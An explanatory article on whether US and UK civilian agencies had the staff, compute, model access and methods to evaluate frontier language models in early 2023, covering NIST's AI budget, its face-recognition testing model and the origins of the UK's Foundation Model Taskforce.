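# What the US and UK governments could do to evaluate frontier AI models in early 2023

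## What would a government have needed to test a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best of its time. In early 2023, which here means from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the end of June 2023, the frontier models were a handful of large language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2. Private companies built these models and did most of the testing. As late as November 2023, the UK government acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the developers' results. Whether the US and UK governments could have run their own tests in early 2023 depends on what such a test requires, which in turn depends on how the models work.

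### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the text so far. A neural network makes each prediction. It consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's weights, also called parameters. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023).

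Training sets the weights. A program runs text through the network, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Meta did this over 1.4 trillion tokens. Work on that scale takes a great deal of computing hardware, or "compute". *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement, describes a supercomputer that the company designed for the purpose with Microsoft's Azure cloud business. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An evaluator needs far less hardware and money, because testing starts from a model that somebody else has already trained.

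Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that changes how a finished model behaves. After its first round of training, a model only continues text, and may respond to a question unhelpfully. To turn one into ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and trained the model on those. People then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use the same technique to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from the first, large round of training, and that fine-tuning with human feedback did not raise its exam scores. A model that refuses a request during testing may therefore still be able to carry it out.

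Running a model doesn't change its weights, and each reply takes only a little computation. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send the model text and receive replies through an application programming interface (API). An outsider with API access can question the model, but someone who holds the weights can also run it privately, fine-tune it and study its internal computations.

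### The models of early 2023

ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced it as "an early demo" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By then OpenAI already had a better model, GPT-4, which it spent six months refining before releasing it in March 2023. An official who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 was therefore using a model from the previous generation.

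The public could use GPT-4 through a $20-a-month subscription or an API with a waiting list. Some observers complained that OpenAI had withheld basic technical details, such as the number of parameters, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases GPT-4* (2023). Anthropic offered Claude by chat and API to customers who requested access, according to *Introducing Claude* (2023). Google's PaLM 2 came in four sizes, and developers could sign up to use it, according to Ghahramani's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023).

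Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA's weights. It considered applications case by case, and people working in government could apply. About a week after the release, somebody posted the model on the forum 4chan for anyone to download, as the trade publication Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. After that, a laboratory with suitable hardware could examine the model in detail without continuing help from any developer. Its findings would have applied to GPT-4 only by analogy.

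| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5 |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta opens LLaMA to approved researchers |
| 3 March 2023 | LLaMA's weights appear on 4chan |
| March 2023 | The UK announces a taskforce on foundation models, another name for large general-purpose models |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Anthropic releases Claude |
| 24 April 2023 | The UK commits an initial £100 million to the taskforce |
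| 4 May 2023 | The White House meets the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| 10 May 2023 | Google releases PaLM 2 |
| 12 June 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK "early or priority access" to models |
| 18 June 2023 | The UK names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce |

The British taskforce shifted its emphasis toward safety during these weeks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* allocated the money to infrastructure and to buying AI for public services, with safety as a condition of wide adoption. In his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) described the same £100 million as funding for AI safety, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first among the new chair's tasks.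 For most of early 2023, the taskforce had only a budget and a plan, and no chair.

### One question, four requirements

Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, which OpenAI used on GPT-4, has about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, but a model may have been trained on the questions. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems it gave GPT-4 were in the training data. In red-teaming, which is less standardized, people or other programs deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or unintended output. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts red-team GPT-4, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk, and used their findings to improve the model's refusals.

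A government is likely to want to know what people can do with a model, as well as what the model can do on its own. For example, can a model help a novice carry out a cyberattack? To answer that question, an evaluator needs people who can design and run the test, access to the model, compute, and a method that gives valid results.

A government would first have needed people who could turn "cyberattack" into specific tasks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) included under cyber-offence finding weaknesses in a system, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside and evading detection. A security specialist would know which of these steps defeats beginners today. The value of the test depends largely on which steps it covers, and the research organisation RAND, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive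 cyberattacks*, advised concentrating on bottlenecks where a little help could quickly produce more successful attacks. The team would also have needed machine learning engineers who could get the model to perform at its best. It might also have needed to know what real attackers were trying to do, which is often secret. The UK government argued that, for this reason, only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security.

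A government would also have needed a way to measure how much a model helps its users. A tester who only watches a novice succeed with a chatbot will credit the chatbot with things the novice could have found through a search engine. Testers usually avoid this by giving two groups of novices the same tasks, one group with only the internet and the other with AI models as well. The difference between their scores is the "uplift". *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of this kind, in which participants worked for up to 13 hours and the group with models scored about four times as high on one of the tests. The novices with models often did worse than the models did alone. A low score may therefore reflect inexperienced users more than a weak model, so a careful evaluator would also test the model by itself. For cyberattacks, both tests could use practice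 systems with planted flaws.

A government testing what a frontier model could do would want a version without the refusals, and would want it before release, while the findings could still affect the developer's decision. A public chatbot may refuse to help with an attack whether or not it is able to. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) gave a small example in a June 2023 letter to Meta. When asked to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT declined and LLaMA wrote it. ChatGPT's refusal did not show that it was unable to write the note. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for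 sound statistics.

How much compute a government would have needed depended on its access to the model. Through an API, the model runs on the developer's machines. At GPT-4's launch price of $0.03 per thousand input tokens, and allowing 500 tokens per question, running all of MMLU would have cost about $210. It would have taken about three hours under the standard limit of 40,000 tokens a minute. Almost any agency could have afforded that, but it would first have had to get through the waiting list. An evaluator working with the model's weights would have had to supply the hardware. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes, more than fits on one of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips. Fine-tuning it to remove refusals or draw out hidden skills generally takes much more memory than running it.

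Even with all of this, a test that found nothing alarming would have been less reassuring than it seemed. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so anyone who had tested it earlier would have underrated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a persistent "evaluation gap" between a model's results before release and its usefulness or risk in the world. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9 per cent of the time in 2023 and about half the time in 2025. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) defines an apprentice as someone with less than a year's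 experience. These figures suggest that a frontier model of early 2023 was poor at hacking on its own, but they are only indirect evidence of how much it could have helped a person.

Test results also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two later models that exceeded that trend. A government that tests once and disbands its team will soon be relying on results from an obsolete model.

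### In-house capability and borrowed expertise

Not everyone on such a team needs to be a civil servant. A government has in-house capability when its own employees can test a model with resources they control, and it borrows expertise when contractors, charities, academics or the developers themselves do the essential work. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as Hogarth's body was renamed that September, shows a government with some of each. In June, the taskforce's parent department had employed one frontier AI researcher. By September, the taskforce was hiring its own team and had brought in ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also brought in the security firm Trail of Bits to study the cyber risks of frontier models. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Trail of Bits work, had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI.

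Borrowing outside specialists was legitimate, and OpenAI did it too. But there were few of them, and some had worked for the companies whose models a government would want to check. A government that depends on them may be unable to repeat a test when a new version appears, or to use secret information in designing one. It also learns less than it would by doing the work itself.

In an American example, the government relied more on outside resources. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) said that thousands of people would test models from seven companies at the DEF CON hacker convention that summer. The companies volunteered their models, and a private firm, Scale AI, developed the platform. Federal documents supplied the principles for judging the models. The White House presented the exercise as independent of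 both government and the companies. That was a reasonable aim for a public event, but it means the exercise isn't evidence of what federal staff could do themselves.

### Testing a model and regulating its uses

A government can have powers over AI without being able to evaluate it. Shevlane and colleagues separate the risk of a particular use, such as the "high-risk" applications in the European Union's draft AI Act, from the dangerous properties of a model, which could matter even in a setting that looks harmless. A regulator concerned with uses might examine a lender's records and decisions to see whether its software discriminates against applicants, without measuring what the underlying model could do for other users. The British AI Safety Institute, by contrast, was set up to test models, but it was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release them.

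In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and three other US agencies jointly pledged to use their existing legal powers against harms from AI. The statement is good evidence that they thought the law covered AI products, but it does not show whether any of them had the staff, computers and access to run something like the cyberattack test.

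## Which US civilian agencies could test a language model?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement laboratory of the US Department of Commerce, came closest to being able to test a language model. NIST keeps the country's official time, supplies reference materials to industry and helps to write technical standards, but it is not a regulator. It had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion a year, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?*. It also had decades of experience in testing face and fingerprint recognition software. But very few of its staff worked on AI, and its best-known tests suited products that do a single task with a right answer.

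### NIST's AI staff and budget

NIST had about 22 AI positions, or roughly one in every 150 jobs at the agency. The most useful estimate comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), a memo to the congressional subcommittees that fund NIST. It asked for 22 more AI positions and $15 million above the 2023 level, and said this would double the AI staff. Anthropic was lobbying, and NIST might have tested the company's models, but NIST's own figures agree. The 2022 budget request from NIST (2021) and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Submission to Congress* (2022) both start from 22 AI positions and $30.4 million.

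Anthropic called its counts approximate because NIST's budget lines sometimes combine AI with other programs. A budgeted position may also be vacant. And "AI" at NIST covered a lot of work unrelated to evaluating chatbots, such as using machine learning to discover materials or simulate hurricanes. Of the 16 people NIST wanted to add in its 2023 request, ten were specialists in applying AI to manufacturing, industrial controls, materials, communications and infrastructure, and only three were computer scientists. If the existing staff had a similar mix, the number who could have designed a test for GPT-4 was well below 22.

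NIST had been asking for more money, and the table compares its requests with what Congress provided. The US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year, so early 2023 fell within fiscal year 2023. The outcomes for 2020, 2022 and 2023 are based on Anthropic's reading of the spending bills.

| Fiscal year | New AI money requested | New positions requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
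| 2020 | $8 million | 12 | Met |
| 2021 | $25 million | 24, some for other technologies | At least $6.5 million and about 7 positions |
| 2022 | $15 million | 16 | Partly met |
| 2023 | $15 million | 16 | Partly met |
| 2024 | $5 million | About 11, by Anthropic's estimate | Undecided until 2024 |

The modest request in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Submission to Congress* was the last that Congress met in full, and the largest shortfall came a year later. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Submission to Congress* (2020) sought $25 million for AI while proposing to cut 391 other laboratory positions to fit the Trump administration's overall spending limit. Schwarber's *Final FY21 Appropriations* (2021) reports that Congress rejected the steep cuts but gave AI much less than NIST had requested. NIST's *Budget Update* shows an AI increase of $6.5 million. The following year's starting figures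 are higher by the same amount and by seven positions, so NIST seems to have got seven of the 24 positions it wanted.

The Biden administration then asked for the same 16 positions and $15 million two years in a row. Two-thirds of the money was for developing standards and measurements, largely through a new partnership with companies and universities. By the second year, the plan was for the partnership to build testbeds (shared facilities for running the same tests on many systems) and benchmark AI regularly. Anthropic says both requests were partly met, but also that staff numbers were flat from the start of 2022 and funding stagnated between 2022 and 2023. NIST's documents don't establish how much it received in 2022, because the agency wrote its 2023 request while the government was still on stopgap funding.

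NIST's request in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, was the smallest of the five. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Submission to Congress* (2023), the agency asked for $5 million for AI, as part of a $20 million increase split equally among AI, quantum science, biotechnology and communications. Agencies start drafting their requests more than a year before the money arrives, so NIST had probably settled most of this one before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's estimate of 11 AI positions looks high. Eleven is about a quarter of the 43 jobs in the shared increase, in line with AI's share of the money, but those jobs include 12 biologists, 18 communications and public safety engineers and only four computer scientists.

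With the funding increase it requested, NIST expected to evaluate one benchmark on its new AI testbeds in 2024, rising to ten in 2028. Without the increase, it forecast zero in every year. Those zeros deserve some scepticism, because an agency asking for money has a reason to make the alternative look bleak. The funded forecast is more telling, because NIST planned to evaluate only one benchmark in the first year even if Congress approved its full request.

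Congress did not finish the 2024 budget until well into that year. Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024) quotes Representative Zoe Lofgren as saying that NIST's total fell by 10 per cent, although FedScoop reported that the legislation allowed up to $10 million for a new AI Safety Institute. By then NIST (2024) was requesting 44 more positions and $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards. The 44 positions were twice the number of people the whole AI program appears to have had in early 2023. Even with the money, NIST could not have filled the jobs quickly, because federal hiring was slow and technology companies paid more.

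### Why a test for faces did not fit chatbots

Anthropic's main proposal was a voluntary testbed for language models, run by NIST and based on its Face Recognition Vendor Test. Through the face test, NIST had experience evaluating developers' software. It first published a specification for how a program should take in photographs and return results. Developers built software to that specification and sent it to NIST, which ran it on its own computers using photographs it kept secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them. NIST then calculated each program's error rate and published the results under the developers' names.

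The calculation is simple because NIST knows who is in each photograph. When the software compares two pictures, it returns a score for how similar the faces are, and the tester picks a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but increases the false non-match rate. To compare developers fairly, NIST could therefore fix the false match rate, for example at one in a million, and see whose software missed the fewest true matches.

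Keeping test questions secret would have reduced the problem OpenAI had when it found some of its exam questions in GPT-4's training data. Giving every model the same test would also have let outsiders compare Claude with GPT-4 without relying on either company's choice of benchmark.

The scoring was harder to transfer. Two photographs show the same person or they don't, but a request for help with breaking into a network can have thousands of replies. Someone with security experience has to judge how much a reply would help an attacker, and experts may disagree. NIST could have kept to multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark, but those are a poor measure of whether a novice could carry out an attack with the model's help. The result would also have depended on how the tester worded the request and how many attempts the model got. The tester's skill matters much less with face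 recognition software, which takes in a picture and returns a number.

NIST would also have had to work out where to run the test. Face recognition companies sent NIST their programs, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' weights to themselves. If NIST had used an API instead, it would have had to send its secret questions to the developer's machines. The questions would have stayed secret only if the developer agreed not to look at them or train on them.

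Companies also need a reason to join a voluntary test. A company with accurate face recognition software gains customers when NIST publishes its score. Anthropic expected similar competition among developers of language models, which seems reasonable for qualities such as accuracy. It is less clear why a company would volunteer for a public ranking of how much its model helps hackers. To find this out, a government would probably have had to keep some results confidential, which NIST's face recognition tests were not set up to do.

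Some of NIST's other work was closer to testing a language model. In its Text Retrieval Conference, research groups run their own search systems on a shared collection of documents and send NIST the results, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. NIST therefore had experience with organizing people to assess text and with testing systems it did not hold. But judging whether a document is about a topic is much easier than judging whether a set of instructions would work.

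NIST had also built a testbed called Dioptra for studying attacks on machine learning software. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI program, told a House hearing in autumn 2023 that researchers could use it with different models, datasets, attacks and defences (*Balancing Knowledge and Governance*). Dioptra was designed to test whether an attacker could make a model fail, for instance by subtly altering its input, rather than what an attacker could do with a model that worked perfectly. Tabassi also told the committee that NIST's efforts were only a small part of the research that testing trustworthy AI would require.

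Anthropic wanted an enlarged NIST to start by cataloguing existing evaluations and checking whether they were scientifically valid, including whether small technical choices changed the scores. NIST would design new evaluations only after that. A government ranking of language models would not have meant much until somebody had done this basic work.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known work on AI in early 2023 was a guidance document, the AI Risk Management Framework. Released in January, it describes how organizations should manage the risks of AI systems they build or use. Congress had ordered it in a 2020 law. NIST asked for public comments in July 2021, then held three workshops and published two drafts, the second in August 2022. Most of the drafting was therefore complete before ChatGPT's release.

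The framework has four parts, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. To govern the risk, it would decide who is responsible for the chatbot and who can switch it off. To map the risk, it would work out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as the chatbot telling a patient the wrong dose of a drug. It would then measure how often the chatbot makes that mistake, and manage the risk by fixing the problem, limiting what the chatbot may discuss or abandoning the project. NIST also describes a trustworthy system as reliable, safe, secure, transparent, explainable, protective of privacy and fair.

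The framework does not include questions about drug doses, a way to score the answers or a pass mark, so the hospital would have to choose or invent them. Two hospitals could follow the framework carefully, use different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. The framework is also voluntary, and NIST does not check whether anyone has followed it properly.

These choices were deliberate. NIST wrote the framework for organizations of every size and in every sector, and Tabassi argued that an accuracy score alone cannot show whether it is wise to deploy a system, because that depends on what the system is for and how much harm a mistake would do. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to know what GPT-4 can do, whoever uses it.

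In June 2023 NIST set up a public working group to adapt the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST staff led the group, which had about 1,000 volunteers by the autumn. One of its four subjects was pre-release testing, so in mid-2023 NIST was collecting advice on how to check a model before release.

### The White House and the National Science Foundation

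The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates science policy across the government. Its National AI Initiative Office did the same for AI. Both offices could bring agencies together, set priorities and influence budgets, but they had no laboratories. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that NIST had assembled to advise the president and the initiative office, had none either.

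The National Science Foundation had far more money. The president requested $11.3 billion for it in *Budget 2024*. It spends most of its money on research by universities and other outside institutions. It could have paid a university to develop better evaluations, and in early 2023 it was preparing to launch an institute for trustworthy AI with NIST. But such a grant takes time to produce results, and the people who learn how to do the testing work for the university. The grant increases the number of experts a government might later hire or consult, without giving the government a team of its own.

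The civilian agencies had substantial funding for AI research and development, but very little of it was for measuring what commercial models could do. FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies* put the total at $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2021, which is about 50 times NIST's AI line. For 2024 the administration wanted 19.2 per cent more, according to a joint report by the initiative office and NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, later told Axios that the White House science office and Congress had both neglected NIST for years, and that this was hampering the president's own AI policy. NIST also had a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million, which competed with AI for funding.

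### Federal tests before July 2023

NIST's accounts of its own work suggest that it had no established program for testing large language models in early 2023, though it is hard to show that no civilian agency tested one. The AI achievements that NIST listed for Congress in March 2023 were the framework, the advisory committee, work on standards, cooperation with other countries and the use of AI in its laboratories. That autumn, Tabassi gave biometrics, computer vision and information retrieval as examples of NIST's evaluations, and said NIST was looking to extend this kind of evaluation to trustworthy AI. Neither list was presented as complete, and both may have left out a small trial.

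At least one group of federal scientists tested a language model. In April 2023 researchers at the National Library of Medicine, part of the National Institutes of Health, published a system called GeneGPT. They gave OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, access to the library's genetic databases and measured how well it answered a benchmark of genomics questions. This was about as easy as such a test could be, because the researchers knew the subject well, they could look up the answers, and the model ran on OpenAI's computers. They did not need a version without safeguards or access before release, because they wanted to know whether the model could be useful to biologists.

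The Federal Trade Commission also employed technologists to support its investigations. The Department of Energy's national laboratories had powerful computers, though the labs are only partly civilian because of their nuclear work. The public exercise at DEF CON did not take place until August.

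## Which UK bodies worked on AI before the Foundation Model Taskforce?

Several UK civilian bodies worked on AI before the Foundation Model Taskforce, but none was responsible for testing frontier models. Most wrote policy or gave advice. The Alan Turing Institute and a data science team in Downing Street did technical work, mostly on other subjects. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took charge of AI policy in February 2023 and in June still had only one frontier AI researcher.

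| Body | Founded | What it was in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | Independent research institute with more than a dozen university backers |
| Office for AI | 2018 | Policy unit, inside DSIT from February 2023 |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) | 2018 | Advisory unit, inside DSIT from February 2023 |
| AI Council | 2019 | Committee of unpaid outside experts |
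| 10 Downing Street data science team (10DS) | 2020 | Technical team serving the prime minister |
| DSIT | February 2023 | Government department with roughly 1,500 civil servants |

Headcounts for the smaller bodies are hard to pin down, and would in any case mix technical staff with policy officials.

### Policy units and advisers

The Office for AI coordinated AI policy across government. It began as a joint unit of the business department and the digital and culture department. It sometimes brought in technical people for short periods. One doctoral student spent three months there, according to the University of Southampton's *Ryan Javanshir, PhD Candidate in Electronics and Computer Science*.

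The office's main publication in early 2023 was the AI regulation white paper of 29 March, which it wrote with DSIT. The white paper continued a policy that dated from 2018. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) calls the policy "sector-led" because each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field. A medicines regulator might look at a chatbot that diagnoses illness, and a financial regulator at one that recommends investments, but nobody had the task of examining a general-purpose model that both chatbots were built on.

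The white paper gave regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and accountability, but no new powers to enforce them. It also proposed central functions, such as a register of AI risks and a team to look for new ones. Roberts and colleagues, two of whom worked at the Turing Institute, liked the idea of these functions but found little detail about their resources. They thought the weaknesses of the British approach would matter most for general-purpose systems, which affect many sectors at once.

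The CDEI advised on the responsible use of data and AI. Its work included bias in automated decisions and "AI assurance", the audits, certificates and other evidence that a buyer might want before trusting an AI product. Its 2021 roadmap set out how private firms might come to sell these checks. This was the closest the policy units came to model evaluation, and they expected the private sector to do most of the work.

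The AI Council had no laboratory, although some of its members had the skills to test a language model. Neil Lawrence, for instance, was a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and had worked on Amazon's supply chain. The government would have had to borrow him from his university to have him run a test.

### The Turing Institute and 10DS

The Alan Turing Institute, headquartered in the British Library, was the UK's national institute for data science and AI, according to its *Turing 2.0* (2023). It started with data science and added AI in 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research, funded the institute, Times Higher Education reported. The institute's main subjects included health and environmental sustainability, according to Times Higher Education's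 *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), though it also worked with the defence and security services.

An institute of this kind could probably have run a benchmark on GPT-4 through an API, much as scientists at the US National Library of Medicine did with Codex. Testing how much a model helped with cyberattacks or weapons would have taken specialists and access that a benchmark does not require. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in September 2023, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) warned that criminals might use language models for fraud and cybercrime, or to find out how to build weapons. The institute's researchers were also not civil servants, so the government would have been borrowing their expertise.

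10DS was part of the government. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that by September 2023, 10DS was helping to provide its researchers with computing infrastructure for fine-tuning models and studying their internal workings. 10DS therefore seems the most likely of Whitehall's civilian teams to have been able to run an open model on hardware it controlled, but this work does not show that it evaluated any models in the spring.

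### One frontier AI researcher

Rishi Sunak created DSIT from parts of the business and digital departments, and it absorbed the Office for AI and the CDEI. (The government abolished DSIT in 2026, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes.) Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, wrote in his first progress report that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants but had "just one frontier AI researcher", who had three years of experience in the field.

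The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD at Cambridge to join. He had some of the right background for testing models. According to his own Cambridge profile, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, he had worked on measuring the capabilities of large language models as a master's student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He had also been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco. But DSIT employed him as a policy adviser to Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, who had recruited him herself. DSIT may well have had nobody whose main job was to test frontier models.

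Hogarth's count covers one department, DSIT. The Office for AI and the CDEI were by then part of DSIT, so the count is some evidence about them too. It leaves out 10DS, the regulators, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Turing Institute, so it does not show that the British state had only one AI expert.

The count also depends on the word "frontier", which Hogarth did not always include. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records him telling a House of Lords hearing in September 2023 that he had found "one lone researcher with a background in machine learning". In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he wrote of "just one AI researcher". These broader versions are harder to believe. A department with a data ethics unit could easily have employed others who had studied machine learning but never worked on large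 models. Hogarth also had a reason to stress how little he started with, because he was reporting how fast his team had grown. The original wording is the safest, and no witness at the hearing named a second DSIT employee who fit that description.

Lawrence, who gave evidence at the same hearing, said that talk of missing expertise left him "a little annoyed", because he had been working with government for seven years and was at the frontier himself. He described this as employment by DSIT, but according to a footnote to the transcript, DSIT was only a few months old, and he had served on the CDEI's advisory board, through the old digital department, and on the unpaid AI Council. His complaint is compatible with Hogarth's count, since ministers had been asking good researchers for advice for years while employing almost none who could test a model.

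Sources disagree about when Rajkumar began. The Frontier AI Taskforce says he joined DSIT in April 2023. When he left in August 2024, though, he wrote that he had spent two years in the civil service, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he had advised both DSIT and its predecessor. That would put his start before February 2023, perhaps as early as summer 2022. He may have rounded 16 months up to two years, and the reporter may have inferred the earlier advisory role. But he also said he had helped create the AI Research Resource, a national computing facility, and the government had already announced funding for it in the March 2023 Budget. Both accounts could be true if he first advised a predecessor department in some looser role and joined DSIT's staff in April. That is the most plausible reading, although no published source confirms it. Neither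 start date changes Hogarth's count for June.

### How the taskforce came about

The UK government first announced the taskforce in the *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, an update of its foreign, defence and security policy. RUSI's *How Refreshing?* dates the document to 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce.

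Although the taskforce originated in a security document, its initial aims were largely economic. In its April announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government wrote about productivity, better public services and the country's competitiveness, and it expected to launch the first pilots in public services within six months. It also wanted "sovereign" capabilities, which usually means that a country can build or run a technology without depending on foreign companies, though the announcement does not define the term. Donelan said in the same announcement that the greatest capability the UK could develop was in the safety and reliability of AI systems.

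The two aims overlap, because a hospital will not use a chatbot it does not trust. But they require different people: mainly doctors and software engineers to check the chatbot's answers, and security specialists to find out whether a model could help somebody attack the hospital's network. Officials trying to spread a technology also have some reason to hope that the tests go well.

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's new Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), helped design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME, and advised ministers while they looked for a permanent chair. Lawrence ran a group that gathered project ideas for the taskforce on DSIT's behalf. One idea was to work with the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government. He told the Lords that the group had no defence proposal because people in that community were hard to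 reach. So in its first months, the taskforce could plausibly have become a team that helped government departments use chatbots.

After his appointment on 18 June, Hogarth put national security risks first. He told the Lords that he still intended to work on the opportunities, and described this as "a sequencing challenge". The UK government promised him the same agility and delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce, the small team that bought the country's Covid-19 vaccines. Formally, he had less freedom, because DSIT's most senior official was responsible for the taskforce's spending, which was subject to the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's.

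### What Blair and Hague said was missing

Five days before Hogarth's appointment, the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published a joint report on AI. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) argued that the government's AI institutions lacked the expertise to "probe and scrutinise" the work of the leading laboratories. The few people with that expertise worked mostly in private companies and were "definitely not in the Whitehall system".

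They thought the advisory system had failed as well. They said it had missed both the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and its use in those models until ChatGPT made headlines. They blamed this partly on neural networks having been unfashionable in Britain until about a decade earlier, so that many senior professors had built their careers on other kinds of AI. They thought asking those professors for advice would not help much, and wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council and listen more to the companies.

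One co-author, James Phillips, had been a special adviser on science and technology in Downing Street, one of the unconventional recruits brought in by Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalls that his team often spoke to AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by what they were building and believed that superintelligent AI was much closer than the public discussion suggested. He also objected that companies chose who evaluated their models and had them evaluated only after they were built. He wanted an independent body to assess the risks, and a proper audit before each release.

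The joint report proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, that would have met most of the requirements for testing a frontier model. It would recruit leading researchers, and its director might come from one of the AI companies. The laboratory would work out the right evaluations and keep some of them secret. The companies would hand over their code and other details of their models, either voluntarily or under a future law. The report also called for strict information security to stop dangerous models from leaking.

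Macon-Cooney and colleagues supported the taskforce but thought it needed more money and fewer Treasury rules. They pointed out that its £100 million was less than a tenth of what DeepMind spent in a year. If, as Lawrence told the Lords, the money was meant to last five years, the taskforce had £20 million a year, or about 2 per cent of DeepMind's roughly £1 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because DeepMind was paying to build models. It is more relevant to Sentinel, which was supposed to invent new and safer kinds of AI as well as evaluate existing ones. Macon-Cooney and colleagues said it would be better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to fund it too poorly to matter internationally.

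### The dispute over the existing bodies

In the report's harshest proposal, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the Turing Institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" of AI, and that the government should wind down the institute's AI work and spend the money on Sentinel. The institute could then concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real objects or systems. They did not accept a shortage of money as an excuse, because Mila and EleutherAI, an open-source research group, had made a lot of progress on fairly low budgets.

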